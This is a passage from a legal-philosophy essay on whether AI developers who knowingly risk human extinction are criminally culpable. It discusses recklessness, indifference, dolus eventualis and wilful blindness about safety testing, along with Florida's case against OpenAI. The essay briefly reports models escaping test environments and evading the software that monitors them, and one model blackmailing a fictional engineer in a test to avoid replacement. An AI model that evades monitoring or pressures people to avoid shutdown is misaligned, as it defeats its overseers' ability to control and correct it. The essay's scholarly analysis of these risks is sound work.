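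The 90% figure isn't fixed, either. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported in September that OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements". The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, though it doesn't prove that they would follow.

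### Endangerment without a death

If D's project kills everyone, no court will be left to try D, so criminal law could help only by acting earlier. Reckless endangerment seems well suited to that because it doesn't require anyone to die or even get hurt. Section 211.2 of the Code defines it as reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury".

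In an English case involving a similar offence, a lodger called Parker set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house without checking whether the neighbours were at home. They were out, so he argued that he had never endangered their lives. The argument failed because the offence covered recklessness about whether he would endanger them.

On its face, reckless endangerment fits D, who is aware of a 10% chance of killing everyone and goes ahead. But lawyers have good reasons to doubt that a prosecution would succeed. In familiar examples, such as firing a gun towards a crowd, past deaths have shown the danger, whereas there is no record of earlier superintelligences. A prosecutor would only have to prove that D had created a substantial and unjustified risk of killing people, but the defence could call distinguished scientists who think the risk is close to zero.

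According to Just Security's guide, the liability of people who make dangerous technology depends largely on whether they could predict a specific harm and how they responded to warnings. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. The guide suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI could likewise protect its developers from liability. It would be odd for this to protect D, because D's system is frightening partly because nobody can predict what it will do.

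Specific warnings can make a prosecution much easier. Marjorie Knoller of California kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. People had told her the dogs were dangerous and advised her to muzzle them, and in about thirty earlier incidents the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. She admitted she was not strong enough to control them. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and murder, although the courts later disagreed about what the murder charge required.

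AI companies are also building up a record of incidents. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, including cases in which models escaped from closed test environments or tried to get round the software monitoring them. Most of the cases examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. But the incidents make further escapes predictable, and a developer who ignored them would find it hard to claim surprise if a model escaped and someone died. They are much weaker evidence that a model will kill everyone, whereas Knoller's dogs had already bitten a neighbour.

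Even a successful prosecution for reckless endangerment would bring only a misdemeanour conviction, which is a strange result for risking eight billion lives. The Code classes the offence the same way however many people the defendant endangered.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a shooting, not extinction. A gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University in April 2025, and the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation a year later. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports his claim that the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy.

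The legal theory is that ChatGPT helped to commit the murders. Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally responsible for it, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. In it, Uthmeier says that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on when to contact the police. They also asked for lists of its managers and employees. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reports that Uthmeier acknowledged that a prosecution over a language model would be "uncharted territory".

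Recklessness would probably not be enough for this theory. Just Security explains that aiding a crime generally requires the purpose of helping it succeed, and that knowledge combined with indifference is usually insufficient. Federal prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies but dropped the case four days into the trial. They convicted officers of Backpage, a website whose staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to keep them online. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about guns looks more like FedEx than Backpage. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a related civil suit, and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises its defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

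The investigation was still open in September 2026. Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, reported on 8 September that Uthmeier would also push for new laws, which may mean he doubts how far the existing ones reach. At the end of the month, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described an inquiry into possible criminal charges. The accused gunman will not stand trial until June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

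Florida's separate civil suit comes closer to D's situation. The state sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and knowingly releasing a dangerous product. Walker and Lotz note that the suit also alleges negligence and gross negligence, so it covers several grades of fault. In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to halt development of new models, citing cases in which OpenAI's systems had bypassed their restraints. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". An injunction could stop a project before anyone died, and Florida could seek one without proving that anyone was criminally reckless.

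## Not caring whether humanity survives

Builders D and E both want cures, and both believe their projects carry a 10% risk of replacement, again meaning everyone's death. D dreads that outcome, while E would not mind it. Most people would think worse of E, but it is harder to say what E has done that D has not, since both knowingly expose eight billion people to the same danger.

### Feelings and conduct

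On a common view of criminal fault, E has done nothing worse than D. People are responsible for what they choose, and on this view D and E have made the same choice. Duff, who rejects the view, illustrates it with a man who sets fire to a hotel. If the man knows he is endangering the guests, he is guilty of reckless endangerment whether he feels bad about them and hopes they get out or feels nothing for them.

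Duff agrees that mere feelings are not the law's concern, but he thinks people also show attitudes in what they do. He calls one of these attitudes practical indifference. A person is practically indifferent to a harm if it counts for nothing, or far too little, in the reasons he acts on. One of Duff's examples is a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he was in the pub and forgot about it. He didn't choose to miss it, so on the choice view he was only forgetful. His bride would rightly reject that excuse, because a man who cared about her at all would have remembered. Duff takes the same view of Miller, a Scottish robber who killed a man by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. If Miller didn't notice that the blow might be fatal, Duff thinks that was because the man's life meant nothing to him.

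On this account, D deserves less credit for dreading replacement than D might expect. A builder who sincerely worries about extinction but cuts short every safety test that threatens a release date is indifferent in practice. E, however, might take every precaution that D takes, perhaps out of professional pride.

Duff accepts that people can knowingly take a risk without being indifferent. Suppose a man repairing a roof throws rubble off it, realising that someone could be below but thinking it unlikely. If he injures a passer-by, Duff thinks it would be harsh to convict him of the same offence as someone who thought an injury probable. D could make a similar plea, since D thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody will die. But the roofer risks injuring only one or two people, and even he ought to check whether anyone is below before throwing the rubble.

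### "So what?" and "It'll be all right"

German criminal lawyers have had to think hard about cases like D's and E's because German law has no category of recklessness. It recognises only intent and negligence, and most crimes require intent (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf 2021, *Developments in German Criminal Law*). Lawyers therefore have to class people who knowingly take risks as acting either intentionally or negligently.

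The weakest form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, covers someone who seriously considers that his act may cause a result and resigns himself to that. (German lawyers also call it conditional intent, but it is unrelated to plans like B's that depend on an "if".) Someone who foresees the same possibility but has reasonable faith that it won't happen is only negligent. German lawyers colloquially describe the first attitude as, roughly, "so what?" and the second as "it'll be all right".

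E's attitude is plainly "so what?", but D's is harder to classify. D hopes things will be all right and thinks they probably will, but someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% can hardly claim to have faith that it won't happen. D has also decided to go ahead despite the risk, and a German court might call that resigning oneself to it.

Duff's *Two Models of Criminal Fault* (2019) uses *dolus eventualis* to divide what English and American lawyers call recklessness into two kinds. Some reckless people accept a possible harm as a price worth paying. Others believe the harm probably won't happen and hope it won't, and Duff suggests that "advertent negligence" may be a better name for their fault. He adds in a footnote that a person can be too indifferent to see the harm as a price at all, because seeing it as a price means seeing it as a reason against acting. D sees everyone's death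 as a terrible price. If E doesn't mind everyone's death in the sense that it doesn't enter into E's reasoning, E has the indifference Duff describes in the footnote.

Duff also holds that people can show this kind of acceptance by failing to notice a risk, as Miller did. A recent objection is that accepting a risk is a way of responding to it, and nobody can respond to a fact he is unaware of. Miller's failure to notice may show that he cared little about human life in general, but not that he accepted this particular risk. Someone aware of a risk also has a chance to hold back that an unaware person lacks, which is a good reason to think him more culpable, all else being equal. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help D or E, who both know the risk.

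### Frank's formula

The German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed testing whether a risk-taker accepts a possible result by asking whether they would still have acted if they had been certain of it. If so, they accepted the result even though they thought it only possible.

D would stop if everyone's death were certain. E would stop too, though E might seem likely to go on, because nobody would be left to cure if everyone died at once. This is a flaw in the formula, and an old German example shows the same flaw. A man at a fair bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand without hurting her. He would not fire if he knew he would hit her, because he would lose the bet, yet he may not care about her at all.

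It is better to imagine that the builders get the cures they want, but that the system is also certain to kill everyone ten years later. D would refuse to build it. E would go ahead, as C is already doing in the belief that success would almost certainly lead to humanity's replacement. On this version of the formula, E is as willing as C to sacrifice everyone and differs mainly in expecting better odds. That is a serious criticism of E, but it doesn't make E as culpable as C, because E has never actually faced C's decision and might not go through with it.

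A more practical test is to compare what each builder would give up to reduce the risk. Suppose that three more months of testing would lower it from 10% to 9%. The delay would save 80 million lives on average, while the cures could have saved at most about 15 million in those months. D would wait. If E refuses to wait because a rival might publish first, E's indifference has affected E's conduct, and a prosecutor could prove it from the laboratory's schedule.

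### Indifference and murder

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing counts as murder, not manslaughter, if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Simons points out that "indifference" here means caring much less than one should. It can't mean having no preference, as when someone doesn't mind whether he watches television or goes for a walk, because that kind of indifference has no degrees.

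A leading case is *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), in which a Pennsylvania teenager put one cartridge in a five-chamber revolver, held it against a younger friend and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the boy. Malone had no wish to hurt him and said he hadn't expected the gun to go off, but the court upheld his conviction for murder. It found that such gross recklessness showed a "wickedness of disposition, hardness of heart, cruelty". D's project is like pulling the trigger once on a ten-chamber revolver that holds one cartridge, with everyone in the line of fire. The main difference is that Malone was playing a game, whereas D has a good purpose. That purpose might persuade a jury that D is not extremely indifferent, even if the risk is unjustified.

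According to Simons, American courts consider several factors in these cases, including:

- whether the defendant meant to expose someone to danger;
- whether he acted for money or from some worse motive;
- whether he created several risks in a short time;
- whether he tried to reduce the risk, which counts in his favour.

Most of these factors concern what the defendant did and why, so E would look worse than D only if E had been less careful or had a worse motive. Remorse afterwards shouldn't count. In *People v. Roe*, another fatal game of Russian roulette, a dissenting judge thought the defendant's remorse weakened the case for extreme indifference. Simons thinks the majority was right to disagree.

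In Germany, the best-known dispute about *dolus eventualis* concerns a street race. On 1 February 2016, two men raced their cars along the Kurfürstendamm in Berlin, running several red lights and reaching at least 160 kilometres an hour where the limit was 50. One of them hit a car that was crossing on a green light and killed its driver. A Berlin court convicted both racers of murder in 2017, which DW's *Murder verdict partially upheld in Berlin car race death* describes as a first for street racers in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice struck down the verdict a year later. The Berlin court convicted both men of murder again, and in its 2020 judgment, *4 StR 482/19*, the Federal Court upheld one conviction and ordered a new trial for the other man. *Murder by Dangerous Driving* also describes a Hamburg driver who received a life sentence for murder in 2018.

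Davaanyam and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the first verdict said that men who drove into a junction at that speed, unable to see what was coming, could only leave it to chance whether anyone died. Two scholars compared this to Russian roulette. Critics replied that the racers were too exhilarated to think about a crash, and that each expected to win and therefore to arrive safely. After the collision, the driver who had hit the victim kept repeating, "How could this happen?" The critics also argued that a crash could have killed the racers, so if they accepted the victim's death they must have accepted their own.

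AI developers could naturally use the critics' last argument in their own defence. They would die along with everyone else, so their willingness to go ahead may suggest they trust that it will be all right. But the racers could have kept themselves safe by not racing. A developer who thinks a rival will build the same system anyway expects much the same danger whether or not he builds it, so his willingness to build tells us little about how safe he thinks the system is.

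In *2 BvR 1404/20* (2022), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against the murder conviction. The court treated the danger of the drive as only one piece of evidence of intent, which judges must weigh with all the other circumstances. By that standard, a 10% risk of extinction alone would not prove that D had accepted extinction.

Duff would probably not call D or E a murderer even if everyone died. He imagines two drivers who speed towards a pedestrian, each knowing that she may kill him but hoping that he will jump clear. The first wants to frighten him, and the second is in a hurry. If the pedestrian dies, Duff thinks only the first driver should be guilty of murder, because she was attacking him. D and E are more like the second driver. A developer who started a dangerous training run to frighten governments into a treaty would be more like the first.

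Relying on *dolus eventualis* also has a practical difficulty. Davaanyam and colleagues note that if racers who accept a possible death are murderers when someone dies, they are guilty of attempted murder when nobody does, and courts are very unlikely to treat every illegal race that way. By the same logic, E would be guilty of attempted murder on starting a dangerous training run, even if it ended safely. The German parliament chose a simpler solution for racing and made it a crime to take part in an illegal race. Courts can now convict racers of that crime without proof that they accepted anyone's death. A similar law against dangerous training runs would apply equally to D and E.

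### Is all fault a lack of concern?

If some reckless people are as bad as murderers because they care too little, then caring too little might also be what is wrong with murderers. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness would then be different signs of the same fault.

An example from the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein, which Simons discusses, makes this idea attractive. One woman burns down her house to kill the man asleep inside and collect on his life insurance. Another woman burns down her house only for the insurance on it. She knows that the fire will kill a man asleep inside and that he would leave within an hour, but she doesn't want to wait. Only the first woman intends a death, yet the second seems worse. The first might deeply regret having to kill, whereas the second would rather kill than put up with a small inconvenience.

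Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan go further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They would replace every crime with the single crime of showing insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. On their theory, people are culpable if they take risks that are clearly unjustifiable, given how large they believe the risks to be and their reasons for taking them. Intention matters because a wish to do harm is a bad reason for taking a risk, not because it is a separate kind of fault. Reviewing the book in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), Simons gives the example of Franklin, who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes someone will bump into him and get hurt. The risk is tiny, but nothing justifies it, so Franklin is culpable.

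This theory, unlike double effect, provides a scale for directly comparing builders who take different risks. If A takes a 1% risk of causing everyone's death for no good reason, and D takes a 10% risk to find cures, one can ask whether the cures justify enough of D's risk to make D less culpable than A. But despite the theory's emphasis on concern, D and E seem equally culpable under it, because they believe the same odds and act for the same reason. E's lack of concern would matter only if it led E to take a bigger risk or act for a worse reason.

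Simons accepts that the arsonist who won't wait is worse, but argues that the two women differ in more than intention. When people are otherwise alike, he judges the one who intends harm to be worse. He imagines two arsonists who each take a 5% risk of killing someone to save an hour. One of them also lights the fire where it will terrify the victim, because she enjoys that, and he considers her more culpable. In his view, people who aim at a serious harm identify themselves with it, while those who knowingly cause or risk it usually give other people's rights too little weight.

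He also doubts that anyone can measure culpability by how little a person values others. A torturer may take great care to keep his victim alive so that he can go on hurting him. He values his victim's life more than many killers value their victims' lives, but is hardly less culpable. Similarly, A might admire humanity and grieve for it but still work to end it, while E might feel no grief at all. So A can be worse in one respect and E in another, and which is more culpable overall depends on the risks they take and the precautions they refuse.

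Simons therefore thinks that "culpable indifference" should supplement, not replace, the usual grades of fault. The idea is vague, and it could lead courts to punish people for unpleasant feelings. If a reckless driver hopes that his victim will die, but the hope doesn't affect how he drives, it shouldn't increase his sentence. Nor should a kind hope that made no difference reduce it. The same would be true of E's calm and D's dread. People may still reasonably blame someone morally for a callous attitude that never led to a wrong. If E runs a laboratory exactly as D would in every situation, E may be a worse person than D but does not deserve a heavier punishment.

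### "On the cosmic level"

Some people in the AI industry talk as E might. After Faggella's symposium on worthy successors, a researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told Vox's reporter over drinks that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving. He reasoned that because companies had trained AI on human writing, the human spirit would live on in a sense.

He gave a reason for his view, which someone who cared nothing for human survival would hardly need to do. The reason is poor, because a library also preserves human writing and nobody would think that made up for the deaths of all its readers. He was also speaking "on the cosmic level", and may feel differently about the deaths of his own friends. Vox does not describe his work, so readers can't tell whether his view makes him any less careful at it.

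More often, builders seem indifferent to the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects several examples. The website accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". In 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be. Amodei reasoned that a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. The website contrasts this with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, which is one ten-thousandth of D's risk.

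The website's explanation is that many of these speakers don't deeply believe what they are saying. They have followed the arguments without imagining the deaths of people they know. If so, their calm is poor evidence of indifference, because people can't accept a risk that isn't quite real to them. The website also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people who would never hurt a child can calmly discuss the end of humanity.

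Altman's remark could also be gallows humour, which is funny only if the speaker and the audience agree that the subject is terrible. Altman did seem to think so, since in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Doctors and soldiers also joke about death, and people don't take this to mean they are indifferent to it. The test of whether jokers care is whether they become serious when they have a decision to make, such as whether to delay a product that has failed a safety test.

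Musk sounds more resigned than amused. He said AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A German lawyer might notice his word "reconciled", because under German law people who resign themselves to a death they may cause can be guilty of intending it. But Musk was talking about what AI in general might do, and he expected it to turn out well. Someone resigned to a disaster would still welcome a chance to prevent it, whereas an indifferent person would have no reason to. *If Anyone Builds It* applies a similar test to builders who say they must stay ahead of China: if they thought both outcomes would be horrible, they would at least bring up an international treaty.

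The researcher at the symposium may have been expressing a considered view, but such views can also be rationalisations. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some ideas, such as the idea that humans are just apes, catch on because they make the loss of humanity seem less tragic. A comforting idea can still be true, so a better test for rationalisation is whether the person sticks to the idea when it becomes inconvenient. Someone who really thinks that AI would carry on what is valuable about humanity should be very worried that it might feel nothing, and should be willing to delay a profitable system until somebody finds out whether it does.

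## Avoiding knowledge of the risk

Builder F wants cures and thinks the risk of replacement, which again means everyone's death, is probably high. F could find out more but chooses not to, so F could truthfully tell a regulator, "I don't know how dangerous it is." Criminal defendants have given similar answers for well over a century. Courts have responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat some people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as though they knew it.

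### The secret compartment and the deep fryer

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell testified that he didn't know about the marijuana, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had reason to think it contained marijuana, and avoided checking so that he could deny responsibility later. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him of knowingly importing marijuana even if he didn't know the drug was there, provided his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

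A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jewell*. Writing for the majority, Browning (1976) reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't certain of. He added that drug traffickers would exploit a rule that required certainty. He also relied on the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't.

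Four judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, objected that the jury instructions did not mention a high probability of drugs or what Jewell actually believed. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs.

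The Supreme Court set out its own test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. The French company SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer with a cool exterior. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its fryer was a copy. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company. The Court could think of no motive for withholding this information from the lawyer except to be able to plead ignorance later. The case was civil, but the Court took its test from criminal law.

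The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for criminal juries, adds an exception for people who sincerely believe the opposite. Taken together, the two sources require a prosecutor to show four things:

1. The crime requires knowledge of some fact, such as that there were drugs in the car.
2. The defendant believed that this fact was highly probable.
3. The defendant deliberately avoided learning whether it was true.
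4. The defendant did not actually believe that it was false.

Simons (2022) studied hundreds of recent cases for *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* and found that courts almost never define "high probability". He thinks the drafters of the Code meant at least more than 50%. That would make the exception for contrary belief puzzling, because someone who sees a 70% chance that a package contains drugs can hardly believe that it contains none. He also points out that the Code's rule applies even to people who didn't avoid learning the truth, so calling it a wilful blindness rule is misleading.

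Courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as telling an employee not to inquire. One federal appeals court has accepted a purely mental effort to suppress curiosity, though it has also said that it doesn't expect every defendant to be curious. F takes an active step by cancelling a safety test that the staff have planned, but if F merely never orders a test, the result could depend on the court.

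### Good and bad reasons for not looking

A laboratory head who never thought to ask whether a model could copy itself onto other computers may be negligent, but she is not wilfully blind, because she suspected nothing. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, require three conditions besides suspicion. She must have good grounds for the suspicion, which excludes the paranoid. She must have neglected "reliable, quick, and ordinary" ways of finding out. And she must want to stay ignorant to escape blame or liability if caught, which excludes people who are merely lazy or incurious.

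Husak and Callender think a person can be wilfully ignorant of something without believing it highly probable. In their example, a stranger pays two tourists to carry one suitcase each to America and tells them that one of the suitcases is empty. Each tourist sees only an even chance that he is carrying something illegal, yet he seems just as wilfully ignorant as if there had been only one suitcase. Husak and Callender think the same of three tourists who know that two of their three suitcases are empty. This matters for AI because developers often put the chance of danger below half. A builder who sees a 30% chance that a model can escape from its test environment, and refuses to check, probably doesn't meet the *Global-Tech* test but could still be wilfully ignorant on Husak and Callender's account.

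Some people who could check a suspicion have a good reason not to. In one case Simons discusses, a driver named Heredia said she first suspected that her car contained drugs when she was on a highway and could not safely stop. A lawyer may have a professional duty not to investigate her doubts about a client's planned testimony. Simons also describes legal philosopher Alexander Sarch's example of a drug company that skips a study of the risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable drug. Even if the company decides wrongly, its decision is nearly justified, so it is less culpable than a company that sells the drug knowing that those few will suffer severe harm.

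F also wants to deliver cures quickly, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk of replacement is 20% and a 30% chance that it is only 1%. The overall risk is then 14.3%, which is higher than D's. Suppose that if the risk is 20%, a year of testing would have an even chance of revealing it, and F would then stop. Testing would lower the overall risk by seven percentage points, saving 560 million lives on average, more than a cure for every cause of death could save in a year.

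A developer could have better reasons than F's for skipping a particular test. Finding out whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen might produce the design, and training a model to show its worst behaviour might make it harder to contain. A developer worried about this would look for a safer test or ask a government laboratory to run the original one, whereas F doesn't want anyone to run it.

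### As culpable as knowing

According to *Global-Tech*, the traditional rationale for the doctrine is that wilfully blind people are "just as culpable" as people who know. One argument Simons mentions for this is that the wilfully blind person would most likely have gone ahead even if he had known. If Jewell would have driven the car even after seeing the marijuana, his ignorance does not count in his favour.

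This argument works against F only if F would build the system whatever the tests showed. F might instead be avoiding the tests because a bad result would make F stop. That would show more conscience, although F has deliberately kept it from affecting the project. The people at risk are in the same danger either way, but compulsory testing would protect them only if F would stop after a bad result.

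Husak and Callender object that wilful ignorance is often not knowledge. They imagine that Smith and Jones each find a gem and believe, on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to test his gem. Jones has a ruby and knows that only diamonds scratch rubies, but he doesn't test his gem because he doesn't want to know. Jones's ignorance is deliberate, yet he knows no more than Smith does. If a statute requires knowledge, a court that convicts someone like Jones therefore punishes him even though he lacked the state of mind that the legislature specified. Husak and Callender think this threatens the principle that there should be no punishment without law.

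According to Simons, they also think the wilfully blind are sometimes less culpable than those who know, and sometimes more. They would require people with suspicions to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but would punish those who don't less than those who know. Kennedy, dissenting again in *Global-Tech*, similarly asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly arranges perjury, and suggested that the answer may depend on why the lawyer stays blind.

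Sarch accepts the equal-culpability claim only in some cases. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that the broadest version covers too many people, and bases a narrower one on a duty to investigate. According to Webster's *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, Sarch holds that a wilfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one, other things being equal, if she is culpable enough for breaching her duty to inform herself. The *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, which discusses Sarch's book, explains that someone with a justification or excuse for remaining ignorant does not seem as culpable as someone who knows. On this account, Heredia would not count as knowing if her story was true.

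Sarch's version is the most useful for F's case because it focuses on how bad the failure to investigate was. F suspects a danger to eight billion people, has staff who could study it, and has no good reason to stop them. It is hard to imagine a worse breach of a duty to inform oneself. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that the courts' own reasoning also commits them to treating some reckless ignorance as equal to knowledge. If so, a builder who shared F's suspicions but skipped the tests out of laziness, rather than to avoid blame, might be no better off than F.

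In his earlier article on culpable indifference, Simons compares two manufacturers. One carefully studies the safety of a design and wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. The other skips safety research to rush the product to market. The first manufacturer knows more about the danger, yet Simons considers it less culpable.

D resembles the manufacturer that did the research, and F resembles the one that skipped it. But Simons's careful manufacturer makes only a small mistake, whereas D's mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people on average. F may also be worse than the hasty manufacturer, which might never have suspected that anything was wrong. If D and F turned out to be running the same risk, F would be more culpable, because F gave up the chance to find the danger and reduce it. But if D's research had shown a 40% risk and D had gone ahead anyway, D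 could easily be more culpable.

### What a test can settle

Jewell could have settled the question by opening the compartment. F can't tell whether a model will kill everyone by inspecting it, because that hasn't happened yet and depends partly on how people use the system, what its successors can do, and whether the safeguards hold.

This limits the doctrine's effect. Suppose F had run the tests and learned that the risk was 20%. Going ahead would then have been reckless, but F is already reckless for going ahead with an estimated risk of 14.3%. Even if a court treated F as knowing everything the tests would have shown, F would still be far from knowing that people would die.

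Simons notes that courts have not applied wilful blindness to results such as death, although in theory they could. He thinks the idea of extreme indifference serves a similar purpose in homicide. He gives the example of an arsonist who turns off a video feed from the house she is about to burn because she doesn't want to know that someone inside is likely to die. A cancelled safety test could likewise be evidence that F had the extreme indifference that can turn a reckless killing into murder.

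The doctrine would fit better if the law concerned what a model can do now. Suppose a statute made it a crime to release a model knowing that it can copy itself to outside computers without permission. A dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, could often show whether the model has this ability. If F thought the ability highly probable and cancelled the test, F would be in much the same position as Jewell. Passing such a test is stronger evidence that a model has the ability than failing is that it lacks it, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out.

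F could also refuse an outside audit, or agree to one and withhold what the auditors need. Giving them a weaker version of the model than the one F plans to release would closely match what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. Someone inside the laboratory might also write a dissenting report. If F hears that a safety researcher has found something alarming and arranges never to receive her report, F has taken an active step and has even more reason to be suspicious. (Whether the company knows what she knows is a separate question.)

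Refusing to put an estimate in writing is concealment rather than wilful blindness. If F privately believes that the risk is 14.3%, leaving it out of the minutes hides evidence of that belief but doesn't make F any more ignorant, so a prosecutor wouldn't need the doctrine of wilful blindness to deal with it. A builder who has persuaded himself that replacement would be good isn't wilfully blind either, at least about the risk, since he may know exactly how large it is.

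Simons thinks that the wilful blindness doctrine is justifiable in principle, but that courts should narrow it or stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately and fairly. He also considers making recklessness sufficient for crimes that now require knowledge. F would then gain little from avoiding the tests, since F's suspicions alone could amount to the awareness of risk that recklessness requires.

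### Who gains from not testing

AI companies have legal reasons not to look too closely at their own systems. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how American tort law, which lets people sue for harm, applies to the most advanced models. It largely defends negligence suits as the main form of liability, but warns that the prospect of lawsuits can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Victims generally have to show that the developer was careless to win such a suit, and the developer's own test results and memos may be the best evidence of that. Ramakrishnan finds this deterrent especially disturbing because society relies heavily on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

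This is a prediction about incentives, not evidence that any particular company has cancelled a test for fear of a lawsuit. Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious about testing. Several have promised to add safeguards or hold back a model if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities, so a bad result can delay a release. OpenAI's 2026 pause in training shows how much a company may have to give up once it takes a danger seriously.

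Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model has behaved in a way closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, the victim's case should be allowed to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would make missing records less useful to a developer. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully solve the problem, and wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate properly.

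Some laws have begun to require this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, document adversarial tests and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers, which makes a dissenting report harder to suppress. But it gives developers considerable freedom to choose their tests, so a builder like F could comply and still avoid the most worrying questions.

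Companies do sometimes publish findings that make their products look bad. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test scenario to avoid being replaced by another system. It also released the model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons. F, by contrast, treats uncertainty as an excuse. Reports like this are good evidence that some developers look for unfavorable results and disclose them, though the reports can't show which tests a company decided not to run.

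The law can still treat a careful company worse than a careless one. Suppose two laboratories release equally dangerous models. The first has run hundreds of tests and recorded several escape attempts. The second has run none, and its managers never thought about escape. If a model escapes and kills someone, the first laboratory's records could help prove that its managers were reckless, while the second's managers were at most negligent. The prosecutors in the Pinto trial likewise relied on what Ford's executives had known. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes some of the advantage of ignorance, but only from managers who suspected the danger and avoided confirming it.

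Knowledge counts against the first laboratory mainly if its managers did too little about what they learned. If they fixed the fault, or delayed the release until they could, their records would help to show that they took reasonable care. The case is harder if a laboratory finds a danger, reduces it as far as it can, and releases the model with some known risk remaining. A court could compare that laboratory's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done, including the tests it would have run. The second laboratory would then have to answer for running no tests, and F for cancelling tests.

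## Believing that replacement would be good

Builder A has no reason to avoid safety tests, because A thinks replacement would be good. Builder D thinks it would be the worst thing that could happen, and takes a 10% chance of causing it anyway. Suppose A's project carries the same risk, so that the odds don't affect the comparison. The usual ranking makes A more culpable, because A aims at the harm. But A is acting on conscience, while D may be acting against it, and that could reverse the ranking.

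### Whether replacement could be good

The doctrine of double effect restricts what people may do to bring about something bad. If replacement would be good, A isn't aiming at a harm, and D's dread is mistaken.

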